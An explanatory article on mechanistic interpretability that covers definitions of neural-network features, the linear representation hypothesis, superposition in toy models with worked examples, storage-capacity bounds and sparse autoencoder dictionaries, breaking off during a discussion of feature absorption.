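# What counts as a feature of a neural network, from single units to aggregate and emergent quantities

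## What the word feature refers to

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the weights, which determine how strongly each unit in one layer affects each unit in the next. Engineers design the training procedure but do not choose the weights, so they can build a working network without knowing how it works. Interpretability research tries to explain how networks work, and mechanistic interpretability is the part of it that studies their internal computations. Many explanations in the field are lists of features, such as a vision model's features for curves and floppy ears or a language model's features for Arabic text and the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers agree on many of the examples but not on what makes something a feature. This disagreement affects where they look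 for features and whether a complete list of them would explain the network.

### Activations, neurons and directions

Suppose a layer has three neurons, units that each output one number. For a photograph of a dog in a park, they output 3, 2 and 4. The list (3, 2, 4) is the layer's activation for that photograph. It is also a point in a three-dimensional space, called the activation space. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and a language model produces a separate activation at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word), but each activation is still a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

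A direction is a fixed set of weights on the neurons of a layer, such as (0.6, 0, 0.8). The activation along a direction is the sum of each neuron's output multiplied by its weight. If the three neurons output 3, 2 and 4, the activation along this direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If the activation is high for photographs of dogs and low for other photographs, the direction is a candidate for representing dogs, even if no single neuron is. A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. For example, the direction (0, 1, 0) gives 2, the output of the second neuron.

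Whether single neurons deserve special attention depends on the layer. In many layers, an activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes different from all other directions. The common ReLU function, for example, replaces every negative number with zero. No such function acts on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model. One could apply an invertible linear transformation to the embeddings and undo it in the weights that follow, and the model would produce the same outputs with entirely different axes. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) therefore usually reserve the word "neuron" for layers whose axes differ from other directions.

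### The linear representation hypothesis

Directions can also serve to build an activation up. Let the dog direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) have strength 5 and let an "outdoors" direction (0, 1, 0) have strength 2. Then 5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 2 × (0, 1, 0) = (3, 2, 4), the activation from the photograph. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features in this form. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write it as

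h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where h(x) is the activation for the input x, each φ is a fixed direction, and each α is the strength of the corresponding feature in that input.

Only this final sum is linear. A network takes many nonlinear steps to work out whether a photograph contains a dog, and the hypothesis is about how the network represents the result. Elhage and colleagues warn that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be, which matters for most later disputes. Two researchers can look at the same activations and disagree about the hypothesis because they started with different lists of features.

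We have good reason to expect the linear format, because a neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. It can therefore pick out a linearly represented feature in one step, whereas other formats would need several layers. Word embeddings also support the linear format, since subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Barez and colleagues also cite the success of linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from activations, and of steering, in which adding a direction to the activations changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Researchers have found many more interpretable directions using sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary.

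Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into two separate properties. Linear representation means that activations are built from feature directions, and linear accessibility means that features can be read along directions. Suppose we add a third feature to the example, "grass", with direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) and strength 5. The activation becomes (3, 5, 8), and reading along the dog direction now gives 8.2 instead of 5, because the grass direction overlaps with it. A different set of weights recovers the 5 in this example, since only the dog direction involves the first neuron and we can divide that neuron's output by 0.6. When there are more features than neurons, which is called superposition, no choice of weights can recover every feature exactly in all combinations.

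*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, separates a weak form of the hypothesis, on which networks represent some or many of their features as directions, from a strong form, on which they represent all or the vast majority that way. Finding more directions supports the weak form, which the essay accepts as well established, but does little for the strong form, because there could still be a great deal that the method cannot find. A complete catalogue of interpretable directions would describe the whole computation only if the strong form held and people could understand the meaning of each direction in isolation. Barez and colleagues list several nonlinear counterexamples and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

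### Content and vehicle

The founding papers of the field use "feature" in two incompatible ways. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, claims that "Features are connected by weights". Weights connect parts of a network, so a feature in this sense must be a part of the network. The same essay also describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and says that the neuron detects these separate things and "not some subtle shared feature". Here a feature is something in the picture. Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word in this second sense, writing of neurons "responding to a single feature", but they also call curve detectors, which are neurons, a feature.

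Philosophers of mind commonly distinguish between the content of a representation and its vehicle. The philosophical essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* applies this distinction to neural networks. The content is what is represented, such as being a dog. The vehicle is the part of the system that represents it, such as a neuron or a direction. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicles and the territory is the content. The sentence "the network has a dog feature" conflates the two.

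The distinction between content and vehicle matters because questions about each call for different experiments. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives as an example of a question about content whether a language model represents causal facts about the world or only the statistics of words, and as an example of a question about vehicles whether it encodes the language of a text in one neuron or in a direction across many. Answering a question about vehicles need not answer the one about content. For example, a researcher may know exactly which direction to change to alter a model's answers about dogs without knowing whether that direction represents "dog" or "fluffy thing".

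Both usages survive. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts, which makes them vehicles. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes, which makes it content. The second paper uses "feature vector" for the direction and "feature activation" for the number that measures how strongly the pattern is present.

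### Competing definitions

Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and found fault with all of them. One counts any function of the input as a feature. This is clear but far too broad, because it gives "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" the same standing as "cat" and "car", even though the first two look like mixtures of the others. Another limits features to properties that people understand. But if AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, relied on some chemical structure unknown to chemists, it would be odd to deny that the structure was a feature merely because nobody had understood it yet.

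They preferred to define a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This includes properties that nobody understands, as well as properties that share a neuron in today's networks, provided that a larger network would separate them. They conceded that the definition is slightly circular. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* raises a more serious objection, that the definition makes sense only if the world already divides into properties of the right size and a big enough network gives each of them its own unit. It is doubtful that the world divides so neatly. "Dog" may be one property or a compound of breeds, and if "greyhound" is also a property, it is unclear whether a network should have a unit for each or treat one as a variation of the other. Examining an existing network can't settle the question, because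 a larger one might divide things differently.

Much everyday research relies on looser notions. Researchers often define features as the computational primitives of the network's algorithm, like the variables an engineer recovers by decompiling a program. But a network may not implement one particular algorithm, and if it does, people may be unable to find or understand it. The convincing examples come from small networks trained on algorithmic tasks.

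In practice the word more often means a salient property of the input that the network represents and that researchers can manipulate with sensible effects on the network's behaviour. This definition suits experimental work, but it leaves out variables that matter only inside a computation. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* gives the example of a loop counter, which tracks how many times a step in a program has run. The program needs the counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the input or the output. If networks contain such variables, a search for properties of the input is likely to miss them.

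Theoretical papers often assume that features exist without saying what counts as one. "Toy Models of Superposition", by Elhage and colleagues, is an example. Because there is no independent record of the true features of real data, the paper uses artificial inputs in which every number is defined to be a feature, and studies how a small network stores them. This is a sound way to study storage, but it doesn't help someone find out what the features of a network trained on real text are.

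Barez and colleagues define a feature operationally, as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to, the presence or expression" of a concept. They define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, which need not have a name in any human language. A feature in this sense is a vehicle, and they deliberately leave its shape open, so a direction or a curved surface can qualify. A structure must be both predictive and causally relevant, so it does not qualify if it merely correlates with the concept or if it affects behaviour without tracking the concept.

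They caution that although a direction that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse a request satisfies the definition, the model may represent refusal in several layers and components, and other structures may satisfy the definition equally well. "A feature for refusal" is therefore safer than "the feature for refusal". The definition also requires the geometric structure to lie in the activation space of some component of the model. This excludes quantities that exist only as an average over a whole response, and knowledge that shows in behaviour but is not represented by any particular structure, however useful they are for explaining the network.

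Some researchers define a feature without requiring it to mean anything. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, defines a feature as a subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional counterpart) of a representation, and leaves it to experiments to determine whether the subspace means anything. Under this definition, almost all features are uninteresting.

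### Four questions to put to a candidate

Researchers don't agree on a definition of "feature", so it is more useful to ask what they have established about each candidate. Is the quantity present in the network? Does the network use it? Does it explain the network's behaviour better than rival candidates do? Is it the only candidate that does?

Presence is both the easiest to establish and the easiest to overrate. A linear probe can predict parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google, with more than 97% accuracy. But as Joshi and colleagues recount, probes of similar capacity can also score well on randomly assigned labels, so a probe's success may partly reflect what the probe itself has learned. They also cite work by Elazar and colleagues, who removed from BERT the information that probes relied on and measured the effect on its predictions. Elazar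 and colleagues found that how easily a probe could extract a property did not correlate with how much the model depended on it.

Showing use therefore requires an intervention, in which researchers change the quantity inside the network and observe what happens to the output. In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding included use among her conditions for representation. On her account, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports it, the network must use the information that its activations carry about a property to perform the task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent that property. The second condition is meant to let misrepresentation explain failure as representation explains success. The paper rejects this condition as a test, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. It also objects to tying the verdict to a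 particular task, because this makes claims about representation less general. Neither objection undermines the requirement of use, but a successful intervention shows only that changing the quantity affects the output under the conditions tested.

A candidate feature can be present in a network and used by the network but still be a poor description of what a neuron detects. Olah and colleagues mention that it is difficult to tell an object detector from a detector of some texture that usually accompanies the object. The two descriptions lead to nearly the same predictions on ordinary photographs, and intervening on the neuron will change the output under either one. Telling them apart requires a case where the predictions differ, such as the object without its texture. Such comparisons are less common than probes and interventions because someone must first think of the rival description.

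Uniqueness is the hardest to show. Joshi and colleagues use the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, experiments on a network narrow the possible descriptions to those that no available experiment can tell apart. If more than one remains, a claim to have found the one true description goes beyond the evidence.

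Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which of them is the real mechanism, and on this view the right way to divide a network depends on the purpose, such as controlling its outputs or understanding how it generalises. That seems right for describing a network. It is less reassuring when two descriptions agree on every case tested but predict different behaviour on a new one, since at most one of the predictions can be correct.

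The curve detectors of InceptionV1 are a favourable case, with evidence both that the feature is present and that the network uses it. Each of these neurons responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular orientation. Images optimised to excite them contain curves, and so do the natural images that excite them most. When Olah and colleagues rotated those images, one detector gradually stopped firing and the next in the family began to fire. These results support the claim that the feature is present. To test whether the network uses it, they examined the weights leading out of the detectors and found that the detectors feed units for circles and spirals, as expected. They then set weights by hand according to their understanding of the mechanism, and the artificial detectors closely mimicked the originals, which strongly supports the explanation. However, they could not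 rule out that some other, rare stimulus also makes the neurons fire, and rebuilding the mechanism does not rule out other adequate descriptions of it.

### Aggregate and emergent quantities

Curve detectors are single neurons. Other candidates are aggregates, which are quantities defined over many units, layers or words, such as a sum or an average. If three neurons output 3, 2 and 4, we can compute their total, 9, whether or not it has any bearing on what the network does. This total still corresponds to a direction, since it is the dot product of the outputs with (1, 1, 1). An average over all the words of a response does not correspond to a direction in this way, because no single activation contains it.

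An aggregate is emergent, as the term is used here, when it supports predictions without the underlying detail. The outputs (3, 2, 4) and (4, 4, 1) both add up to 9. If the later layers treat them alike, the total is enough to predict what follows. If the later layers read the dog direction instead, they receive 5 in the first case and 3.2 in the second, and the total is an aggregate but not emergent. Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description with a shorter one that puts many detailed states into the same class. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) illustrates it with fluids. A molecular description follows the position and momentum of every particle, while fluid dynamics predicts the flow using only bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass.

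In papers on language models, "emergence" usually has a different meaning, the sudden appearance of an ability as models grow. In one well-known example, a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Later work found that some such jumps become steady improvement when success is measured on a more gradual scale. Emergence in the sense of coarse-graining doesn't require a jump. The dispute over jumps is about how abilities develop and doesn't affect whether a trained network contains a quantity worth calling a feature.

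Krakauer and colleagues argue that a claim of emergence about a language model should identify both the coarse-grained quantity and the small-scale mechanism that produces it. They point out that engineered systems routinely ignore irrelevant detail because someone designed or trained them to, so a smooth large-scale description of a network's behaviour is not very surprising.

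## Five features stored in two dimensions

Each curve detector in InceptionV1 responds to one kind of thing, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. One such neuron responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. In language models, neurons that respond to only one feature seem to be rare. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, traces the idea to early work on embeddings by Arora and colleagues, among others, who found that the embedding of an ambiguous word is roughly a sum of vectors for its senses. For "tie", the largest vectors lie close to words for clothing and for competition records, as Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues recount in *Towards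 a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026).

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues were the first to demonstrate superposition beyond doubt in a neural network. They used a toy model, a network small enough that they could inspect every weight.

### The toy model

The input is a list of n numbers, x, and each number counts as one feature. In a vision model, x₁ might measure the presence of a floppy ear. In the toy model the numbers are random. Each is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a shorter one, h, and then tries to rebuild it:

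h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a grid of weights in which each column is one feature's direction. Multiplying x by W adds up the directions, each scaled by its feature's strength, so the representation is linear by construction. Multiplying h by Wᵀ (W with its rows and columns swapped) reads each feature back along the same direction. The bias b then adds a constant to each reading, and the ReLU replaces negative results with zero.

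Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, which is the sum of

Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

over all features and inputs. The importance Iᵢ sets how heavily an error in feature i counts, because some features matter more than others to a real task. A classifier of dog breeds, for instance, gains a lot from detecting floppy ears.

Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features of different importance and two dimensions to store them in. With 0% sparsity, the network stored the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. With 80% sparsity, it stored the four most important features as two pairs, with opposite directions within each pair, and dropped the fifth. With 90% sparsity, it stored all five in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

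The network needs the ReLU to store five features in two dimensions. A purely linear network stores only the two most important features at every level of sparsity, because any overlap between two directions causes errors, and these always raise the loss at least as much as storing an extra feature lowers it. With the ReLU, an overlap that pushes the reading of an absent feature below zero adds no error, since the output is still zero. A negative bias also removes small positive errors.

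### The pentagon worked through

Five features, labelled A to E in order around a circle, have directions of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart. If only A is active, with strength 1, the reading along any direction is the cosine of its angle to A. The reading is 1 for A, 0.309 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.809 for C and D, which are 144 degrees away. A bias of −0.309 on every feature exactly cancels the false readings for B and E.

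| Active features (strength 1) | Readings for A, B, C, D, E | Output after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309 | 0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 1.309, 1.309, −0.5, −1.618, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and C | 0.191, 0.618, 0.191, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is active, the network returns A at 0.691 and gives no false signal for any other feature. The bias that sets the neighbours' outputs to zero also weakens A. Trained networks compensate by making the directions longer. In this example, a length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.447 would return A at full strength.

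When A and C are active together, each reduces the other's reading to 0.191. The bias pushes both readings below zero, so neither feature appears in the output. B lies between them and receives 0.309 from each, so after the bias it appears in the output at 0.309, although it was absent from the input. This unwanted effect of one feature on another's reading is called interference.

A better method of reading h could not fix this error, because two different inputs produce the same h. The directions of A and C add up to 0.618 times the direction of B, so the activation is identical to the one that B alone would produce at strength 0.618.

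Some pairs can be active together without causing errors. When A and B are both active, each adds 0.309 to the other's reading, which offsets the bias, so the network recovers both perfectly.

### Why rare features can share space

At 90% sparsity, if the features are independent, 59% of inputs contain no active feature, 33% contain one and 8% contain two or more. A network that stored two of the five features would miss at least one active feature in 27% of inputs. If each feature were active 1% of the time, 0.1% of inputs would contain two or more active features, and the same network would miss at least one in 3% of inputs. As features become rarer, the share of inputs with two or more active features therefore falls much faster than the share in which this network misses one.

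*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an even smaller example in which the comparison is exact. It stores two features in one dimension by pointing them in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A ReLU reads the first feature from h and the second from −h. Both readings are correct unless both features are active, in which case h is zero and the network misses both. The expected squared error is therefore 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always reporting the other as absent has an expected squared error of p. Sharing the dimension is better whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 its error is fifty times smaller.

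Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) made the argument rigorous in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*. They proved upper and lower bounds on the error of similar small networks, and these bounds closely agree when features are very sparse.

The one-dimensional example also shows that a linear probe can score poorly on a feature that is present. The best linear readout of h explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features become, while the ReLU readout becomes nearly perfect as they become rarer. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) uses the term non-linear superposition for features that a nonlinear decoder can recover and a linear one cannot.

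Real features are not independent. Fur and ears tend to appear in the same photographs, and if A and C also tended to occur together, the pentagon above would be a bad arrangement. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks tend to place features that occur together at right angles, or side by side if there is no room, and features that rarely occur together on opposite sides. This fits the arithmetic above, where the neighbours A and B could be recovered when both were active, but A and C could not.

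### From neurons to directions

Suppose that A points along the first axis of the hidden layer. The first hidden unit then outputs

A + 0.309B − 0.809C − 0.809D + 0.309E

where each letter stands for the strength of that feature. A researcher who studied this unit alone would find that it responds to everything, even though each feature has a perfectly definite direction. The axes of this layer are arbitrary, like those of word embeddings, since rotating the whole pentagon would leave the network's output unchanged.

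Elhage and colleagues describe such a layer as having no privileged basis. To create one, they added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. The features now lined up with neurons. At low sparsity, many neurons were monosemantic, meaning they responded to a single feature. As sparsity rose, more became polysemantic, and some networks contained both types.

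A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons, but it can't give each feature its own neuron when there are more features than neurons. If real networks also have more features than neurons, a researcher who examines neurons one at a time is looking at mixtures of features and should look for directions instead. According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), this reasoning led to sparse autoencoders.

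Elhage and colleagues summarise the possibilities as four properties, each stricter than the last:

- A representation is decomposable if we can describe it in terms of features whose meanings do not depend on the values of the other features.
- It is linear if, as in the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has a direction.
- It is free of superposition if the matrix WᵀW, which contains the overlaps between all the directions, is invertible. This is impossible with more features than dimensions.
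- It is aligned with the basis if each feature has a neuron to itself.

The pentagon is decomposable and linear but has neither of the other two properties. Elhage and colleagues expected decomposability and linearity to be widespread in real networks, and the other two to hold only sometimes.

Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence of superposition than they seem, because they can also arise without it. Shi and colleagues consider two features on perpendicular axes and rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular and there are still as many dimensions as features. They also cite work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough neurons for every feature, where random starting weights can tie several features to one neuron and training may never separate them. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured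 how much each of these causes contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

### Features chosen in advance

The toy model proves that ordinary training can produce superposition. The features are present in the hidden layer, and the network uses them, because its only task is to reproduce them. But we know what the features are only because the experimenters built them into the data. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

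Even in the toy model, the network does not always store the features that the experimenters had in mind. When two features a and b always occur together and there is room for only one direction, the network stores their normalised sum, (a + b)/√2, and discards the difference between them. Someone who saw only the activations would count one feature where the experimenters had put two. When the features are rarer, the network stores them separately. Whether a and b count as one feature or two therefore depends partly on how often they occur and how much room there is. A network short of room may represent a mixture such as "cat plus car", which is a reason not to dismiss that mixture as a feature.

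The results also depend on the loss. *alternative models of superposition* describes a variant that scores the network only on active features, so a false signal for an absent feature does not increase the loss. With this loss, the network stores dozens of features in two dimensions without any nonlinearity. A language model learns to predict text rather than to reconstruct a given list of features, so it is unclear which loss is the better guide to what it does.

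The evidence for superposition in real language models is indirect. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, argues that superposition is an observed fact because sparse autoencoders have extracted millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than the model has dimensions. Barez and colleagues say superposition is still a hypothesis and note that such methods can find interpretable features even where there is none. Guha's argument works only if the extracted items are features of the model and are distinct from one another, which researchers dispute.

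Researchers can also look for side effects of interference. Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition formed, the toy model became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. Shi and colleagues describe a later experiment by Stevinson and colleagues on small classifiers. All 1,000 attacks failed when the hidden layer was wide enough to give every class its own dimension. These results support the idea that interference makes small networks vulnerable, but superposition is only one of several possible reasons why large networks are vulnerable.

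### How many features fit

A plane has at most two mutually perpendicular directions, and a space of d dimensions has at most d. But the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. Whether a network can use them all depends on how many features are active at once and how the next layer reads them.

Garg and colleagues proved that a layer with width proportional to k² log n can store n features, of which at most k are active at a time, so that a fixed weighted sum can read each one to within a small error. Their construction gives each feature a random direction. In d dimensions, two such directions typically overlap by about 1/√d. Up to k features can interfere with a reading at once, so each overlap must be smaller than the permitted error divided by k, which requires d to grow with k².

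They also proved that any linear scheme needs a width of at least about (k²/log k) × log(n/k), so no other arrangement can do much better. Going from a million possible features to a trillion only doubles log n, so it roughly doubles the sufficient width, while doubling the number of active features quadruples it.

Nonlinear methods need far fewer dimensions. Classical results in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, give a width of about k log(n/k) for n features with k active. Ignoring constant factors, a million features with ten active need about 115 dimensions, compared with about 1,400 for linear reading. But the classical method has to search all the feature lists that could have produced an activation for the one with the smallest total strength. A neuron cannot do this because it takes only a single weighted sum. Garg and colleagues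 also showed that adding a bias and a ReLU to the linear readout makes little difference to the width required.

These limits apply if the readout must work for every allowed combination of features. The toy model's loss is an average, which is easier to keep low. For features that are either on or off, Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that the toy model's own ReLU readout, with well-chosen directions, identifies the active features in almost all random inputs when the number of active features is up to the order of d/log n. To guarantee success on every input, that number must stay below about √d, which again makes the required width proportional to k².

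A trained network may store fewer features than it has room for. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained large versions of the toy model with 10,000 features, about 50 of them active at a time. The networks always stored more features than they had dimensions. Below a critical width, however, they stored some features and not others, even though all the features were equally frequent and equally important. The critical width grows roughly as k log(n/k), where n is the number of features and k is the number active at a time. When some features are more frequent than others, the network is more likely to store the frequent ones. When all are equally frequent and important, the statistics of the data don't favour any of them, so we couldn't work out which ones a particular network had stored even from a perfect description of the data.

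Storing features is also easier than computing new ones from them. Shi and colleagues describe results by Adler and Shavit on networks that check whether pairs of features are active together. If a network of fixed depth and numerical precision must be able to perform any selection of these checks, the maximum number of checks grows slightly more slowly than the square of its width. The number of features it can store grows exponentially with its width.

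Guha tried to estimate how many directions are available for features in real language models. He used the spread of angles between token embeddings to estimate how much overlap a model tolerates. In one group of models, mostly with larger dimensions, the embeddings were nearly perpendicular, with an estimated tolerance below 0.1, but in another group they were not. The estimated number of available directions is extremely sensitive to the tolerance, and Guha only hypothesizes that the findings for embeddings extend to features. The result is an upper limit on the number of directions, and a model need not have a feature for each.

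### Separate directions for writing and reading

Elhage and colleagues built the toy model to write and read each feature along the same direction. Garg and colleagues proved that this is not necessary. A feature has a representation vector, which the network adds to the activation when the feature is present, and a probe vector, which it uses to read the feature back. These two vectors can be almost perpendicular.

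To see how, suppose each feature i has its own direction cᵢ, and let u and v be two further directions. All have length 1 and, for simplicity, are perpendicular to one another. Write each feature along cᵢ + 3u and read it along cᵢ + 3v. The shared cᵢ contributes 1 to the reading, while u and v contribute nothing because they are perpendicular to each other and to every cᵢ. The reading therefore recovers every feature exactly, with no interference. Yet the angle between a feature's writing and reading directions is about 84 degrees, and the writing directions of any two features are only about 26 degrees apart. With more features than dimensions, the directions cᵢ must overlap slightly, and the recovery becomes approximate.

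Each feature's reading direction is nearly perpendicular to the writing directions of the other features, which prevents interference even though the writing directions can be close together. A small angle between two features' writing directions therefore doesn't show that the features interfere.

The strange geometry depends on long vectors. In the example, each vector has a length of about 3.2, but the dot product of a feature's writing and reading vectors is only 1. Garg and colleagues showed that if all the vectors have a length close to 1 and the readings are accurate, each feature's writing and reading directions must nearly coincide, and different features must be nearly perpendicular. Nobody has shown that trained language models meet these conditions in general.

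Where a feature's reading and writing directions differ, "the direction of a feature" is ambiguous. Steering a model towards a feature means adding its writing direction to the activation, whereas probing for the feature means looking for its reading direction. In the example, if adding the writing direction increases the feature by 1, adding the reading direction increases it by 10 but also increases each of the other features by 9. An experimenter who found a direction with an accurate probe and then steered with it could easily conclude that the network has no separate feature there.

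## Dictionaries of different sizes learned from the same model

The experimenters who built the toy model chose its features, so they could check which direction the network had given to each. Nobody has a list of a language model's features to check against. Researchers often look for candidate directions by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the model's activations. The SAE learns a dictionary of directions, and researchers often call its entries the model's features. But whoever trains the SAE chooses the dictionary's size, and dictionaries of different sizes contain different entries. Researchers disagree about whether these dictionaries each contain part of one true list of features or are just different useful ways of dividing up the same activations.

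### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation x, they compute

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x′ = Df + c

The encoder turns x into a long list f with one number for each dictionary entry. An entry is called a latent, a word that leaves open whether it is a feature of the model. Each row of E is the direction along which the SAE reads a latent. The decoder then approximates x by adding up the latents' output directions, which are the columns of D, each scaled by its number in f. The toy model squeezed many features into a few dimensions, and the SAE is meant to reverse this by expanding an activation into many more latents than the activation has dimensions.

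Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the numbers in f to zero. Some newer SAEs have no sparsity penalty. A TopK SAE, for instance, keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero.

Rebuilding the photograph's activation (3, 2, 4) from a dictionary of the three neuron axes takes all three entries, with strengths that add up to 9. A dictionary with the dog direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the outdoors direction (0, 1, 0) needs two entries, with strengths of 5 and 2 that add up to 7. Both rebuild the activation perfectly, but the penalty is lower with the dog and outdoors directions. It is lower still with a single "dog outdoors" entry pointing at (3, 2, 4), which needs a strength of only 5.4. However, this entry fits only photographs with the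 same ratio of dog to outdoors. A large dictionary has room for many more such specialised entries than a small one.

Latents came to be called features because of the superposition hypothesis. If activations are sums of a few feature directions, then directions that reconstruct them sparsely are good candidates for those features. Early results were also encouraging. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) recounts how Anthropic's researchers presented SAEs in 2023 as a source of "learned features" that were easier to interpret than neurons. In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary had about 34 million latents, including ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and sycophantic praise. When the researchers set a latent for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum activation and asked how to get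 to a nearby grocery store, the model's answer changed from walking to walking across a bridge.

Anthropic believed that even this dictionary was orders of magnitude short of a complete set of features. Ronge and colleagues point out that Anthropic did not precisely define a complete set. When they repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1, an open model, they could extract latents and steer with them, but the steering was sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context.

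### Moving latents between dictionaries

Researchers hoped that larger dictionaries would approach a canonical list of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, define a canonical list as unique, complete and atomic (its entries do not divide into smaller ones). Earlier work had shown that latents tend to split as dictionaries grow. In Anthropic's 2023 experiments, one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, became three latents in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. If splitting were the only change, a small dictionary would describe the model completely but coarsely.

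Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents between them, which they call stitching. If adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improves the reconstruction, the latent carries information that the smaller one lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already represented the same thing, and the addition counts it twice. In that case, the latent can replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

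The cosine of the angle between latents' directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular, predicted well which of these would happen. Latents from the larger dictionary that had a cosine below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller one tended to improve the smaller one when added. The dictionary of 1,536 latents had 657 of these relative to the dictionary of 768, and adding them all cut the smaller one's error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine with its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary is only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent is active, the smaller dictionary's average error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rises from 2.23 to 2.52.

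Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but this would also be true if the model had a canonical list of features longer than the dictionary. The evidence that latents are not atomic challenges the idea of a canonical list more. Leask and colleagues took the 49,152 directions in one of their large dictionaries and trained a second SAE to rebuild them from a dictionary of 2,304 "meta-latents", with about four active for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

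A language model could usually identify a latent from descriptions of the meta-latents in its decomposition, picking the right one out of five 73% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so the large dictionary seems to contain combinations of entries from smaller ones.

However, the meta-latents explain only 55% of the variance in the directions. The other 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The result is also about the geometry of the dictionary, so it does not show that GPT-2 computes "Einstein" from these parts or that later layers read the parts separately.

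### Latents that fail to fire

The sparsity penalty can also distort a latent that seems easy to interpret. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents for the first letter of a word, a property that anyone can check. One SAE trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B had a latent that fired on most words starting with S but not on "short". A latent specific to that word fired instead.

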